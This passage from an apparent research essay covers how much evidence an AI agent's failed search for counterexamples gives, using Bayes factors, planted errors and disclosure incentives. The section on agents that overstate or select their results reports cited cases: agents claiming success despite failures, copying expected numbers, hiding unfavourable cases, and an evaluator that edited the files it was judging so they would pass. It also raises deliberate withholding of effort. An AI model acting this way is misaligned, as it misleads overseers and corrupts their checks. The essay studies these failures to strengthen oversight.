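The Bayes factors assume no false alarms, which is reasonable because an external judge checks every counterexample. Each factor applies only to errors like those in its set. The same model's failure to find a counterexample is six times stronger evidence of correctness for an easy USACO program than for a hard UOJ one. Deng and colleagues likewise note that their own system's failure to find a counterexample does not establish that a program is correct.

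These sets differ from REFUTE, so the rise from 9% to 67% or more is not an exact measure of progress. But it is large enough that an early-2025 estimate of search power is useless for a current model. Tools and training also affect the success rate. Qwen3.6-35B broke 16% of the programs in the two collections without tools and 41% when it could run code. After Deng and colleagues trained it to find counterexamples, it broke 63%.

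Counterexamples are probably harder to find for claims about circuits than for claims about programs. A program's source code is short and readable, and it describes exactly what the program does. A network's weights are also completely available, but nobody can read them the way they read code. However, an agent testing a claim about a network's output doesn't need a reference solution, because it can run the network.

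### Tests that a narrow hypothesis always passes

An agent can miss a counterexample by looking only where the hypothesis predicts a positive result. In a 1960 study of this habit, the psychologist Peter Wason told people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 followed a rule and asked them to discover it by proposing other triples. Many guessed "even numbers increasing by two" and tried triples such as 8, 10, 12. The rule was "any increasing sequence", so every such triple fitted it and none could show that the guess was wrong. Proposing 1, 2, 3 would have refuted the guess, because that triple fits the rule but does not consist of even numbers increasing by two.

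Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi (2026), in *FALSIFYBENCH*, built a version of this game with categories of words and gave 12 language models up to 20 turns to find each rule. For example, the three starting items might all be vertebrates when the rule is "animals". The best model, GPT-5.2-Chat, found the rule in 75 of 100 games. The models that relied most on positive tests, which propose items that fit the current hypothesis, tended to do worst. Positive tests made up 27% of GPT-5.2-Chat's tests. For the models without extended reasoning, the share was 66% to 82%, and none of them won more than 41% of its games.

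Bertolazzi and colleagues follow a 1987 analysis by Joshua Klayman and Young-Won Ha, in which the best test depends on how the hypothesis H is wrong. If H is too narrow, only an item outside H can refute it, and if H is too broad, only an item inside H can. If H and the true rule partly overlap, either kind of test can work. The games began with examples that encouraged narrow hypotheses, which favoured models that used negative tests, so these results do not mean that negative tests are always better.

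Suppose an agent claims that an attention head copies names, when it in fact copies any noun that occurs only once. In every sentence where the head should copy a name, its behavior will match the claim. The broader alternative predicts the same behavior, so even a thousand such sentences will have a Bayes factor of 1 between the two. A sentence about a hammer and a saw could refute the claim. If the agent instead claims that the head copies nouns, when it copies only names, the same sentence is a positive test, and it exposes the error. An agent's log should therefore include tests both inside and outside the range of the hypothesis.

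### Reading activations instead of running the experiment

Agents might search better if they could read a network's activations to identify likely counterexamples. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, tested whether tools for reading activations help an agent predict the effect of changing a prompt. They first built CHIVE, a pipeline in which one agent looks for unexpected behaviour in a model's ordinary responses, proposes causes, and tests them by editing the prompt.

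In one case, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a function called randomNum in 26 of 30 responses. Its parameters were named "max" and "min", although the code did not use them as a maximum and a minimum. After the agent renamed them "a" and "b", the model made the error in one of 30 responses. This supports the explanation that the names caused the error.

Karvonen and colleagues then showed other agents the original conversation and a proposed edit, and asked whether the edit would change the behaviour. An edit counted as effective if it had changed the frequency of the behaviour by at least 50 percentage points, and as ineffective if the change was at most 15 points. Some agents could also use one of three tools: a sparse autoencoder, which listed the active features; an activation oracle, which answered questions about the activations; or a natural-language autoencoder, which described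 the activations in words.

None of the tools improved the predictions. The result held for two target models, and for agents running on Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The tools' output usually included the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but hardly ever a causal link between them. The natural-language autoencoder's output explicitly included such a link for only 0.6% of the claims about effective edits. In a blog post about the study, Karvonen and colleagues recommend treating causal claims based on these tools as no more than suggestive.

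The agents in the experiment were not allowed to edit prompts or patch activations, because either would have nearly given them the answer. The experiment was also about explanations of behaviour, not mechanisms. Its results are therefore not evidence against intervention, and a tool that predicts behaviour poorly might still help test what a feature represents. But if an agent has only read activations and found nothing wrong, there is little reason to think that a causal claim would hold up in an experiment.

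### Measuring search power with planted errors

None of these studies measures the search power of a particular agent against a particular kind of false hypothesis. An experimenter can measure it with planted errors, as described earlier. If the agent refutes 18 out of 20, the natural estimate of π is 0.90, and a failed search then has a Bayes factor of 10 in favor of the hypothesis, assuming no false alarms.

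Twenty trials leave a lot of uncertainty. A one-sided 95% lower bound is the value of π at which an agent would catch 18 or more of the 20 errors only 5% of the time:

Σ C(20, i) πⁱ (1 − π)²⁰⁻ⁱ = 0.05, summing over i = 18, 19 and 20.

Here C(20, i) is the number of ways to choose i errors out of 20. The solution is about 0.72, which gives a Bayes factor of only 3.5. A search that finds no counterexample would then raise the probability of H from 0.3 to 0.60 instead of 0.81.

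| Planted errors found | Estimated power | 95% lower bound | Bayes factor at the lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 of 20 | 0.90 | 0.72 | 3.5 |
| 45 of 50 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 5.0 |
| 90 of 100 | 0.90 | 0.84 | 6.1 |
| 180 of 200 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 7.0 |
| 20 of 20 | 1.00 | 0.86 | 7.2 |

To show with 95% confidence that an agent's power to detect errors is at least 0.9, an experimenter needs 29 planted errors if the agent catches all of them, or 61 if it misses two. To show that the power is at least 0.99, the agent must catch all of 299 planted errors. A failed search can have a Bayes factor of 100 only if the power is at least 0.99, so most claims of a Bayes factor that large will lack the evidence to support them.

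The lower bound is deliberately cautious, and averaging over the possible values of π gives a best guess instead. If all values from 0 to 1 were equally likely beforehand, then after 18 successes in 20 the agent has a 3/22 chance of missing the next error, and a search that finds nothing has a Bayes factor of 7.3. This figure is suitable for betting on the hypothesis, while using 3.5 guards against having overrated the agent.

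The experimenter should also include true hypotheses. UOJ's collection contains only faulty programs, so a model that called every program faulty would get a perfect score for its verdicts. Deng and colleagues added correct programs to their benchmark for this reason. If an agent raises no false alarms on 20 true hypotheses, its false-alarm rate could still be as high as 0.14. Using that rate with the lower bound on power reduces the Bayes factor from 3.5 to about 3.0. Including true hypotheses also makes it harder for the agent to assume that every hypothesis contains a planted error, an assumption that could make it search harder than usual.

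A planted error must actually be false. If the experimenter swaps the roles of two heads that do the same job, the altered hypothesis may be just as accurate as the original, and an agent that fails to refute it has made no mistake. Haklay and colleagues' method could help avoid this. It swaps the weights of two heads and measures how much the model's predictions change. In the IOI circuit, swapping one name mover head with another changed the predictions less than swapping it with heads of other types. Heads that can be swapped with little effect are poor candidates for a planted error.

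Well-known circuits are also bad candidates for planted errors. If an experimenter tells Claude that head 9 in layer 9 of GPT-2 small is a duplicate token head, Claude may reject the claim because the head's published role was in its training data. It would then catch the error without a good experiment, and its measured power would greatly overstate its power on a circuit nobody has described.

### Do planted errors resemble natural ones?

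Software engineers have studied a similar problem for decades. In mutation testing, they count how many mutants, or deliberately altered programs, their tests detect. The count is useful only if tests that detect mutants also detect programmers' real mistakes.

The evidence is mixed on whether tests that detect mutants, which are small, automatically generated changes to a program, also detect real faults. In 2005, James Andrews, Lionel Briand and Yvan Labiche found that mutants were about as easy to detect as real faults, while faults that people had planted by hand were harder to detect. In 2014, René Just and colleagues examined 357 real faults in five open-source programs. For 73% of them, the tests that exposed the real fault also detected mutants that the earlier tests had missed. The remaining faults included mistakes in the algorithm that no small change imitates. In 2018, Mike Papadakis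 and colleagues found only a weak correlation between the share of mutants that a set of tests detects and its ability to find real faults, after controlling for the number of tests.

Planted errors can therefore show that a search is poor, but a good score on them does not guarantee that the search will find natural errors. In an extreme case, some of the programs that Sinha and colleagues collected for REFUTE contained code that contestants had deliberately inserted to fail only when one particular number appears in the input. Random testing would almost never find such a fault, but anyone who read the code would notice it at once. Sinha and colleagues left these 21 programs out of the benchmark because their counterexamples were trivial to find.

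Before CHIVE, interpretability researchers had found that activation-reading tools helped agents uncover unusual behaviours that they had trained models to hide. The same kinds of tools did not help with the natural behaviours in Karvonen and colleagues' study, so it would have been a mistake to assume that the earlier success would carry over. The tasks differed in other ways too, so the results don't show whether the tools failed because the behaviours were natural rather than planted.

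An experimenter can get closer to natural errors by collecting hypotheses that once seemed plausible. CHIVE's ineffective edits are examples, since the investigating agent thought each one promising enough to test. An agent like HyVE produces similar material whenever it refutes its own hypothesis. Such a collection is also biased, because it contains only errors that some test has already caught. Published explanations that later researchers corrected would add some errors that survived longer, provided the agent being tested has not read the corrections.

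Planting several kinds of error and reporting the results separately also helps. Suppose ten of the 20 planted hypotheses assign a role to the wrong head, and the agent refutes all ten. The other ten describe the right role but claim too wide a range of inputs, and the agent refutes eight. If four out of five natural errors are of the second kind, the power against natural errors is 0.84 rather than 0.90, and the Bayes factor is 6.3. For a hypothesis that is likely to be wrong only about its range, the relevant result is eight out of ten. The 95% lower bound on that power is 0.49, so the Bayes factor from a failed search may be only about 2.

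## What the searcher gains by finding and reporting a counterexample

Power measured on planted errors applies to a real search only if the searcher tries as hard, and is as willing to report what they find, as in the trial. Popper similarly required that the evidence come from sincere attempts at refutation.

One objection is that a researcher's state of mind cannot change the logical relation between evidence and hypothesis. If two agents run the same 500 interventions on the same network and get the same results, both sets of results support H equally, even if only one agent was trying to refute it. John Maynard Keynes argued similarly in 1921 that it makes no difference whether someone proposes a hypothesis before or after examining the cases that support it. Sincerity is also hard to verify, and Mayo doubts that even Alan Musgrave, a defender of Popper, would accept a psychological requirement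 that other people cannot check.

The objection is correct when readers know every test and result, including the informal trials beforehand, because the searcher's hopes then add nothing. But someone who reads "no counterexample found" rarely has such a complete record, and has to estimate how many tests the searcher ran, how well aimed they were, and whether the report would have included a bad result. The searcher's motive is evidence about all of this, and therefore about the search power π. This evidence is imperfect, since a sincere searcher can be incompetent and an indifferent one can follow a procedure that catches most errors.

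### The reporting step

Suppose that, if H is false, a searcher has a 90% chance of finding the error but reports only half of the errors found. The search power is then 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. With no false alarms, the lack of a report favors H by a Bayes factor of 1/(1 − 0.45), or about 1.8. If the searcher reported every error found, the factor would be 10. Starting from a prior of 0.3, the lack of a report raises the probability of H to 0.44 with half reporting and to 0.81 with full reporting.

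If H is false, this searcher misses the counterexample 10% of the time and finds it but doesn't report it 45% of the time. The searcher has therefore seen the counterexample in 82% of the cases where a false hypothesis survives, so better search tools would hardly help.

An agent may withhold a result without meaning to deceive. When it sees a circuit fail on one prompt, it may blame a bug, drop the prompt as untypical, or try other random seeds until the failure disappears. Each response is sometimes right, but a searcher who hopes that H is true will tend to choose them more often when a result is unwelcome. An experimenter can measure reporting separately from finding by including a known failure among the agent's test cases and counting how often it appears in the final report.

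### Checking a counterexample and checking silence

Anyone with the network can rerun a reported counterexample, often within minutes, and if the result holds up, the finder's motive no longer matters. When no counterexample is reported, a reader has to repeat the whole search or trust the searcher's account of it. A sponsor can therefore pay for counterexamples without trusting anyone, but needs a good deal of trust in the searchers to conclude anything from a lack of reports.

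Paying for counterexamples also attracts false ones. In 2019, the curl project, which develops a widely used program for transferring data, began offering a bounty for security flaws. In July 2025, its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, wrote that only about 5% of that year's submissions described real flaws. Many of the others were AI-written, and he ended the bounty in January 2026.

Suppose a reward raises a searcher's power from 0.45 to 0.85 but also raises the false-alarm rate α from 0 to 0.3. The Bayes factor in favor of H when no counterexample is reported rises from 1.8 to 4.7. But an unchecked report multiplies the odds against H by only 0.85/0.3, or 2.8. If rerunning exposes 95% of the false alarms and confirms every real counterexample, α falls to 0.015 and a confirmed report multiplies the odds against H by 57. The reward is therefore worth offering as long as someone has the resources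 to rerun the reported counterexamples.

Noisy measurements need more care, because a searcher can try many comparisons and report one that looks striking by chance. In *Inference After Coding Agents*, Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026) gave four AI agents simulated data in which every true effect was zero, and asked for a compelling finding. A valid test would give a significant result 5% of the time, but the agents reported one between 54% and 98% of the time. An agent told to find a counterexample could easily produce a spurious one in the same way.

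Their remedy relies on the fact that an experimenter can reset an agent and run it again, which is impossible with a human analyst. They rerun the agent on subsamples of the data and calculate

λ = (how often it picks the analysis when the result looks favourable) / (how often it picks the analysis overall).

If the agent ignores the results when choosing which analyses to report, λ is 1. In a reanalysis of data on immigration and support for welfare, GPT-6-Luna had a λ of 2.42, even though it had explicitly tried to restrain its search. This means favourable results were 2.42 times as common among the analyses it reported, and correcting for that raises a reported p-value of 0.03 to about 0.07. In simulations, the correction brought the rate of false findings back to nearly 5%. For a circuit, a simpler safeguard is to rerun the reported counterexample on new prompts of the same kind.

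### Authors, rivals and the economics of disclosure

Searchers differ in what a counterexample is worth to them.

| Searcher | What a counterexample brings | Main reason to discount silence | Main reason to doubt a report |
|---|---|---|---|
| The hypothesis's author | Damage to the author's own result | The author may explain failures away | Few, since the report is against the author's interest |
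| A rival | A publication and support for another hypothesis | The rival may never have searched | The test may be unfair to H |
| A paid bounty hunter | Money | The reward may not cover the cost of searching | Submitting a weak claim costs little |
| An AI agent | Whatever its training and instructions reward | The user may seem to want H to be true | The user may seem to want a counterexample |

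In separate papers in 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed when silence from an interested party is informative. They considered a seller who knows a product's quality and can prove it at no cost, but cannot lie. Suppose quality is spread evenly from 0 to 100. If buyers assumed that products of undisclosed quality averaged 50, every seller above 50 would reveal the true figure. The remaining products would average 25, so sellers above 25 would reveal theirs too, and so on until only the worst had any reason to stay silent. Buyers can therefore infer low quality from a seller's silence.

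The author of a mechanistic hypothesis resembles the seller. If everyone knew that the author had searched for counterexamples and could publish a provably complete record, a missing record would mean that the search had found one. But readers may not know whether the author searched at all. Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that silence is ambiguous when the seller might have no information to disclose. Suppose the author searches with probability s, finds the error 90% of the time if H is false, and publishes only clean records. The Bayes factor for a missing record is then

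(1 − s) / (1 − 0.1s).

This is 0.53 if s is 0.5 and 0.11 if s is 0.9. So a missing record is strong evidence against H when the author almost certainly looked.

In the same model, a clean record has a Bayes factor of 10 however much the author wanted H to be true. This result assumes that the author can prove the record is complete. The author usually can't, because deleting an unfavourable run leaves no trace. Publishing the search plan in advance would help, as would keeping the log on a server where the author cannot edit it.

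A rival is in the opposite position, because a rival who has a counterexample can prove it and benefits from doing so. So if a rival reports nothing, either the search failed or the rival didn't search. If a rival searches only half the time, and each search has a 90% chance of finding the error if there is one, the power is again 0.45 and the Bayes factor is 1.8. If readers know that the rival searched, the Bayes factor is 10.

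People do not reliably draw these conclusions. In a laboratory version of the seller's problem, Ginger Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin found in 2021 that participants who received no disclosure were not sceptical enough, and that participants with bad news often withheld it.

Selective publication has similar effects on a larger scale. In 2008 Erick Turner and colleagues compared journal reports of 74 antidepressant trials with US Food and Drug Administration files. The agency had judged 38 of the trials positive, and journals published 37 of these. Of the other 36 trials, 22 were never published and 11 were published in a form that made them look positive. Turner and colleagues could count the missing trials only because companies had to register them with the agency, whereas no such register exists for searches for counterexamples to claims about circuits.

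The bias can also hide support for a hypothesis. An outsider's failure to refute a circuit is a null result, and researchers often abandon those. Annie Franco, Neil Malhotra and Gabor Simonovits reported in 2014 that about two thirds of the null results in a set of 221 social science studies were never written up. The hypothesis's author is therefore likely to publish failed searches, while a rival, whose failed searches would be stronger evidence, is not.

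Adversarial collaboration, which Daniel Kahneman promoted, is meant to combine the rival's motive with a duty to report. Researchers who disagree settle in advance on an experiment and on which results would count against each side, and they publish whatever happens. In 2025 a consortium published such a test of two theories of consciousness, with 256 participants and laboratories committed to neither theory. Some results contradicted predictions of each theory. The theories' supporters did not abandon them, so the method does not guarantee agreement, but it put on record failures that supporters working alone might have left out. The dispute over subspace patching was a good candidate for this method, since the two groups obtained similar measurements and then disagreed about what the patch had tested.

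### What an unclaimed bounty shows

A bounty gives many people the rival's motive, but it does not oblige any of them to search. A hunter who cares only about money will search if

P(H is false) × (chance of finding the error) × reward > cost of searching.

Suppose the reward is $1,000, a serious search costs $200 in time and computing, and a hunter would find an error 90% of the time if H is false. If the hunter gives H a probability of 0.3, the expected reward is $630 and the search is worthwhile. At a probability of 0.95, the expected reward is only $45, so such a hunter won't search. An unclaimed bounty is therefore least informative about hypotheses that people already believe. It also becomes less informative over time, because each month without a claim makes further searching look less profitable.

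A searcher may also gain more by keeping a counterexample secret than by reporting it. RSA Laboratories offered $200,000 for the factors of a 617-digit number and withdrew the prize, unclaimed, in 2007. Anyone with a secret method for factoring such numbers could have read other people's encrypted messages, which might be worth far more than the prize. The lack of a claim was some evidence that academic researchers had no such method, but very little evidence about intelligence agencies. Similarly, someone who wants to get around a language model's safety mechanism could gain more by using a counterexample to a claim about that mechanism than by reporting it.

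A lack of reported counterexamples is more informative if a sponsor pays for the search as well as the find. ERROR, a programme based at the University of Bern, pays reviewers a fee to check a published paper and a bonus that depends on the seriousness of any errors they find. The fee means that someone looked, and planting errors would show how well they looked. If a sponsor offers the same bounty on descriptions of 20 circuits, including five that it deliberately wrote to be false, and searchers refute four of those five, the estimated power of the search is 0.8. If they refute none of the five, the lack of counterexamples to the other 15 probably means that nobody tried.

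### AI agents that overstate or select their results

An AI agent has no career to protect, but its training can still favour some conclusions. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (2026) describes four attempts at autonomous research in which the agents repeatedly claimed success despite clear failures. It attributes this to training on human ratings, which tend to reward agreeable answers. This explanation is plausible, but the four attempts did not test it.

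Goodfire, a company that uses agents to study neural networks, has seen the same tendency. In *You and Your Research Agent*, it calls agents "biased toward optimism". Its examples include a final report that emphasised the one input in 100 with a positive result, and agents that mistook obvious bugs for breakthroughs. In a counterexample search, a report like that would leave out 99 cases where the hypothesis failed.

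Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), in *The Story is Not the Science*, examined 30 interpretability projects, 20 by agents and ten by people, with an evaluator agent that could read and run the code. One agent tried to replicate the IOI circuit and concluded that its results "strongly" supported the hypothesis. But its circuit retained −4.2% of the model's logit difference, which means that on average the wrong name got a slightly higher logit than the right one. Another agent called a circuit important although disabling it had only 0.73 times the effect of disabling random components. In both cases the counterexample was in the agent's own output, so the search had reached and exposed it, and only the report failed. Bai and colleagues suspect that the first agent remembered the published conclusion, so it may not have been trying to please anyone.

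Access to the expected answer can weaken reporting in the same way. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues, 2026) included ten tasks that were impossible because data or code was missing. Claude Code and Codex, another coding agent, recognised all ten when they had only the study's files. When they also had the published paper, Claude Code's rate fell to 63% and Codex's to 90%, because they tended to copy the expected number from the paper. These figures are rough because they come from only ten tasks, each run three times. But if an agent that finds errors 90% of the time reported 63% of those it found, its silence would have a Bayes factor of 2.3.

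An agent may also apply different standards to its own ideas. *Position* (2026) describes agents that had to find a measurement for telling particles apart. One was given a false claim to start from and correctly rejected it on the evidence, but then defended its own choice of measurement with three claims that its tables contradicted. Of the 15 agents outside the control condition, four defended a measurement with physics that did not fit their data. This is a reason to give a hypothesis to an agent that did not propose it.

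Users can push an agent toward or away from finding a counterexample. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (2026) reports that, in a company's tests of changes to its products, people who wanted positive results sometimes got an agent to recommend removing the data from unfavourable days. The company now audits completed sessions for such requests. Readers of a report on a failed search should likewise ask for the prompt, since the same agent can write a different report when told to "confirm that this circuit is right" than when told to "find where this circuit fails".

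Even the reported size of a search may be wrong. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) checked 256 numerical claims in papers by research agents. About four in five of the claims without proper support used a number from the agent's files that belonged to a different experiment, metric or run. A check that looked only for the number somewhere in the files would have accepted 87% to 95% of these. So if an agent writes that it tested 1,000 prompts with no failures, a reader should confirm that the 1,000 and the zero come from the same run.

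*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) reports no hidden or misrepresented experiments in the code and model calls from two research projects. The agents gave up their initial, more marketable claims in favour of negative results, although seven of 11 people had expected them to select or manipulate results. Two projects are a small sample, but they show that overstatement is not inevitable. Reporting rates evidently vary with the agent and the task, so an experimenter has to measure the rate for the search in question. An agent might also deliberately withhold effort, and its failure to report a counterexample would look the same as that of an agent that had tried.

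### The falsification-first proposal

Fa and Culjak, in *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments* (April 2026), propose that scientists judge agent-assisted claims by a falsification-first standard, under which a result is incomplete until it includes the best available attempt to refute it. They argue that agents can make such attempts with little more effort than the original analysis takes, so omitting them is harder to excuse. Journals would ask for a runnable package of code and data, and reviewers would use agents to try to refute the main claim.

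To show the need for this, they gave two agents the same US health survey. One was told to find that people with more vitamin D in their blood have fewer symptoms of depression, and the other to find no relationship. Both succeeded by choosing different but defensible methods. The first estimated that each extra unit of vitamin D goes with 0.0045 fewer points on a depression questionnaire (p = 0.0006). The second estimated a change of +0.0005 points per unit, with a 95% interval from −0.0050 to +0.0060.

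The second interval includes the first estimate, so the two results do not contradict each other, although Fa and Culjak call these conclusions conflicting. The second agent's analysis was less precise. If the true relationship were as strong as the first agent estimated, the second analysis would detect it only about 36% of the time, so not detecting it favours no relationship by a Bayes factor of about 1.5. An agent that wants to find nothing can choose a weak test, and so can an agent that has to attempt a refutation but would prefer it to fail.

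The standard therefore needs a measure of how good the search was. Otherwise an author could meet it with a search that had almost no chance of finding a counterexample even if one existed. Fa and Culjak suggest that the agent that produced the analysis should also act as its critic. This is convenient, but it preserves the agent's blind spots and any preference for its own conclusion. Goodfire has had some success with a separate critic. In one example, GPT-5 caught an error in an experiment that Claude Sonnet 4 had written. Critics need checking too. In early runs, Bai and colleagues' evaluator sometimes edited the files it was judging so that they would pass, although its instructions forbade this. A journal that adopted the standard could ask for the critic's complete log and its results on errors planted to test it.

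The proposal suits circuits better than the medical data Fa and Culjak designed it for. They warn that an agent with a fixed data set can only rearrange existing observations, and that ruling out rival explanations usually requires new experiments. An agent that studies a network can run new interventions at any time, so it can try to refute a hypothesis with experiments from the start.

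## Stopping the search and repairing the hypothesis

An agent that can run new experiments at any time will usually rewrite its hypothesis when it finds a counterexample and then search again. It tends to stop when a search finds nothing. By then, it will have run most of its tests on earlier versions of the hypothesis rather than on the one it reports.

### How InterpAgent revises a label

InterpAgent, which Marin-Llobet and Ferrando published in May 2026, works this way on features. It starts from a label, often one that a language model wrote in a single pass. It then runs its 12 predicted positives and 12 matched negatives through the network and records the activations.

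InterpAgent scores each label on seven metrics. Two depend on the size of the activations: a t-test of whether the feature fires more on the predicted positives than on the negatives, and Cohen's d, the difference between the two average activations divided by their pooled standard deviation. The remaining five rely on other language models. In one, a model reads the label and ten texts in random order, then tries to pick the five on which the feature fired. InterpAgent ranks the competing labels on each metric, averages the ranks, checks where the top label scored badly, and writes a new version.

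The loop ends after a fixed number of rounds, such as five, or earlier if the same label stays on top, its average rank has improved by less than 0.5, and new negatives reveal no further counterexamples. The default instructions printed with the paper are looser and let the agent stop once a label predicts 80% of the test prompts correctly and a language model's confidence in it reaches 85%. With 24 prompts, a label can meet the 80% standard with four wrong predictions. When Marin-Llobet and Ferrando ran the loop on 14 neurons of another network, the hypotheses got 75% of the test prompts right on average, so a label can reach the end of the loop with known counterexamples.

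To find out whether revision helps, they let up to four refined labels for each feature compete with the one-shot label.

| Model writing the labels | Features | One-shot label ranked first | A refined label ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 1,600 | 36.6% | 63.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 300 | 20.8% | 79.2% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 60 | 16.7% | 83.3% |

Marin-Llobet and Ferrando conclude that refinement consistently beats the one-shot label, but their comparison favours refinement because it sets four refined labels against a single one-shot label. If all five were equally good and noise decided the ranking, a refined label would come first 80% of the time. With Gemini, one came first 79% of the time, and with Claude, one came first for 50 of 60 features, where chance would give 48. With GPT-4o mini, the one-shot label came first more often than any single refined version did. The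 chance figure of 80% may be too high, because refined labels for the same feature tend to resemble one another. If they always scored nearly the same, chance would be closer to 50%, and 79% would be a real improvement. Comparing the one-shot label directly with the last refined one would settle whether refinement helps.

Revision clearly helped for the feature whose label changed from technology and troubleshooting to informal French. The one-shot label had a d of 0.00, and the best refined label had a d of 2.53. But two other refined labels for this feature show how noisy the tests are. One mentions French colloquial expressions and syntax in informal discussions of technology and troubleshooting, and has a d of 2.24. The other mentions informal French syntax and colloquial phrases in the same kind of discussion, but has a d of −0.72, meaning the feature fired less on the predicted positives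 than on the negatives. The two labels claim almost the same thing, so most of the difference must come from the prompts. An agent that had seen only the second result could have discarded a good label.

### What a final clean round shows

Suppose that in the last round the feature does not fire on any of the 12 negatives. Even if these were a random sample of the texts that the label excludes, the feature could fire on up to 22% of such texts at 95% confidence by the sampling bound from earlier, since solving (1 − p)^12 = 0.05 gives p = 0.22. The negatives are not a random sample, because the agent wrote them to resemble the positives. They may be harder than ordinary text, but they also depend on what the agent considered a near miss.

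Adding up the rounds does not solve this problem. InterpAgent's summary gives the total number of test cases, which would be 120 after five rounds of 24, including 60 negatives. Sixty clean negatives would lower the bound to 4.9%, but only if all of them tested the final label. If the wording changed after every round, the first 48 tested other labels. Some of those are also relevant to the final label, since a prompt in plain English is a negative for every version that mentions French, but the agent saw those results before it wrote the final label. The printed instructions also put revision after testing within each round, so when the budget runs out, the newest wording may have been checked only in the final ranking, with no prompts written to test it.

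Stopping at the first clean round causes a further problem. Suppose every label the agent writes for some feature is wrong, and the feature fires on 10% of the negatives for each. A single round of 12 negatives is clean with a probability of 0.9^12, or 0.28, so one planned round with no failures would have a Bayes factor of 3.5 in favour of a correct label. An agent that may revise and try again for up to five rounds will get at least one clean round with a probability of

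1 − (1 − 0.28)^5 ≈ 0.81.

A reader who learns only that the loop ended with a clean round therefore has a Bayes factor of about 1.2.

A reader with the complete log can count the last round on its own, with a Bayes factor of 3.5 for the final label, whatever rule the agent used to stop. But the reader also sees how many earlier labels failed, and four failures in a row are a reason to give the fifth label a low prior. The simplest remedy is to freeze the label's wording and run a new round that the agent cannot use for revision. If 24 new negatives were all clean, the Bayes factor against the same kind of error would be 12.5. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando put the cost of the whole loop at about $0.006 per feature with GPT-4o mini, so an extra round would be cheap.

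### Can evidence used to build a hypothesis support it?

The case for a fresh round assumes that old results cannot test a label that the agent wrote to fit them. Philosophers have long debated this issue as prediction versus accommodation. A result is "use-novel" for a hypothesis if nobody used it to build the hypothesis. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) quotes Ronald Giere's 1984 argument that only use-novel results can count as evidence. Giere wrote that known facts built into a hypothesis had no chance of refuting it, so their fit is no evidence that it is true.

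Colin Howson, a Bayesian critic of Mayo, argued that data can support a hypothesis built from them. Suppose we draw 1,000 tickets from an urn, putting each one back, and 300 are black. These draws strongly support the hypothesis that about 30% of the tickets in the urn are black, even though we used them to build it. Mayo makes a similar point about the average of a class's test scores. If we calculate the average and take the result as our hypothesis, the hypothesis will fit whatever scores we found, but it would not have fit them if it were false. A fit is worthless as evidence only if it would have occurred even if the hypothesis were false.

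John Worrall, who has defended the importance of use-novelty since the 1970s, accepts that such evidence gives a limited kind of support. A creationist can explain fossils by supposing that God created the rocks with fossils in them. The fossils then support this detailed version of creationism for anyone who already accepts creationism, but they are no reason to accept creationism itself. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Worrall calls this conditional confirmation. It typically arises when scientists use evidence to set a value that a general theory leaves open.

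Suppose an agent studying a circuit finds that a name-copying head fails on some long sentences, and amends the hypothesis to say that the head copies names only up to 40 tokens away. If we already know that distance matters, the failures are good evidence for a limit of 40 tokens rather than 20 or 80. But on Worrall's account, they are no evidence that distance matters.

A Bayesian calculation shows that this is sometimes too strict. Suppose the agent has tested 12 sentences and ordered them by distance, and the head copied the name in every sentence up to some point and in none after it. The cutoff hypothesis fits only 13 of the 2^12, or 4,096, possible patterns of success and failure, one for each place the cutoff could fall. If success had nothing to do with distance and each sentence had an even chance of failing, a pattern with a clean cutoff would turn up 0.3% of the time. The Bayes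 factor for a cutoff is therefore 4,096/13, or about 315, even though the agent chose the cutoff after seeing the results.

The Bayes factor is this large only if the agent had few options. If it had sorted the sentences by 50 different properties and reported the one that gave a clean cutoff, a clean cutoff on at least one of them would appear by chance up to 16% of the time, and the Bayes factor might be only about 6. At the extreme, a repair that lists every failed sentence as an exception can fit all 4,096 patterns, so it was certain to fit and the Bayes factor is 1.

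So when an agent can add any qualification it likes in plain English, a case used to write a repair cannot also test it. This rule is too strict when the repair only sets one number within a fixed formula. Few logs record how many other repairs an agent considered, which makes it hard to calculate how much support the old cases give. New cases avoid this problem. They also protect against what the philosopher Peter Lipton called fudging, in which people under pressure to fit an awkward result may accept an unnatural hypothesis without noticing that it is unnatural. A language model that writes a repair and then rates its coherence could easily do the same.

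### Repairs that explain and repairs that only exclude

New cases can show that a repaired hypothesis is true, but it may have become true by claiming very little. Imre Lakatos examined this problem in *Proofs and Refutations*, first published as a series of articles in 1963 and 1964. It takes the form of a classroom discussion of Leonhard Euler's conjecture that for every polyhedron

V − E + F = 2,

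where V, E and F are the numbers of corners, edges and faces. For a cube, this is 8 − 12 + 6. A student then offers a cube with a smaller cube-shaped hole inside it, for which the sum is 16 − 24 + 12 = 4.

One student responds by redefining "polyhedron" to exclude the hollow cube, which Lakatos calls monster-barring. Another restricts the conjecture to a class of solids that seems safe, such as convex ones, which Lakatos calls exception-barring. Both moves save the conjecture, but neither explains why the formula fails for the hollow cube. The restriction to convex solids also excludes many non-convex ones for which the formula holds.

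Lakatos preferred a third method, lemma-incorporation, which finds the step in the proof that the counterexample violates and makes it a condition of the theorem. Augustin-Louis Cauchy's proof removes one face of the solid and stretches the rest flat. A hollow cube can't be flattened this way because its inner surface is separate from its outer one, so the repaired theorem covers only solids that can be. This condition also explains why the formula fails for a solid shaped like a picture frame, and the theorem still covers the non-convex solids that the cautious student gave up.

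Each kind of repair could be applied to the IOI circuit's failures on sentences about kisses and necklaces. A defender could say that the circuit explains the task except when the sentence mentions a romantic object. This is exception-barring, and it does not remove all the known failures, since four of the ten worst cases involved a basketball. The exception is also vague. One of the objects in the test sentences was a ring. A defender could call rings romantic if the circuit fails on them and jewellery if it works, so no result with a ring could count against the amended hypothesis.

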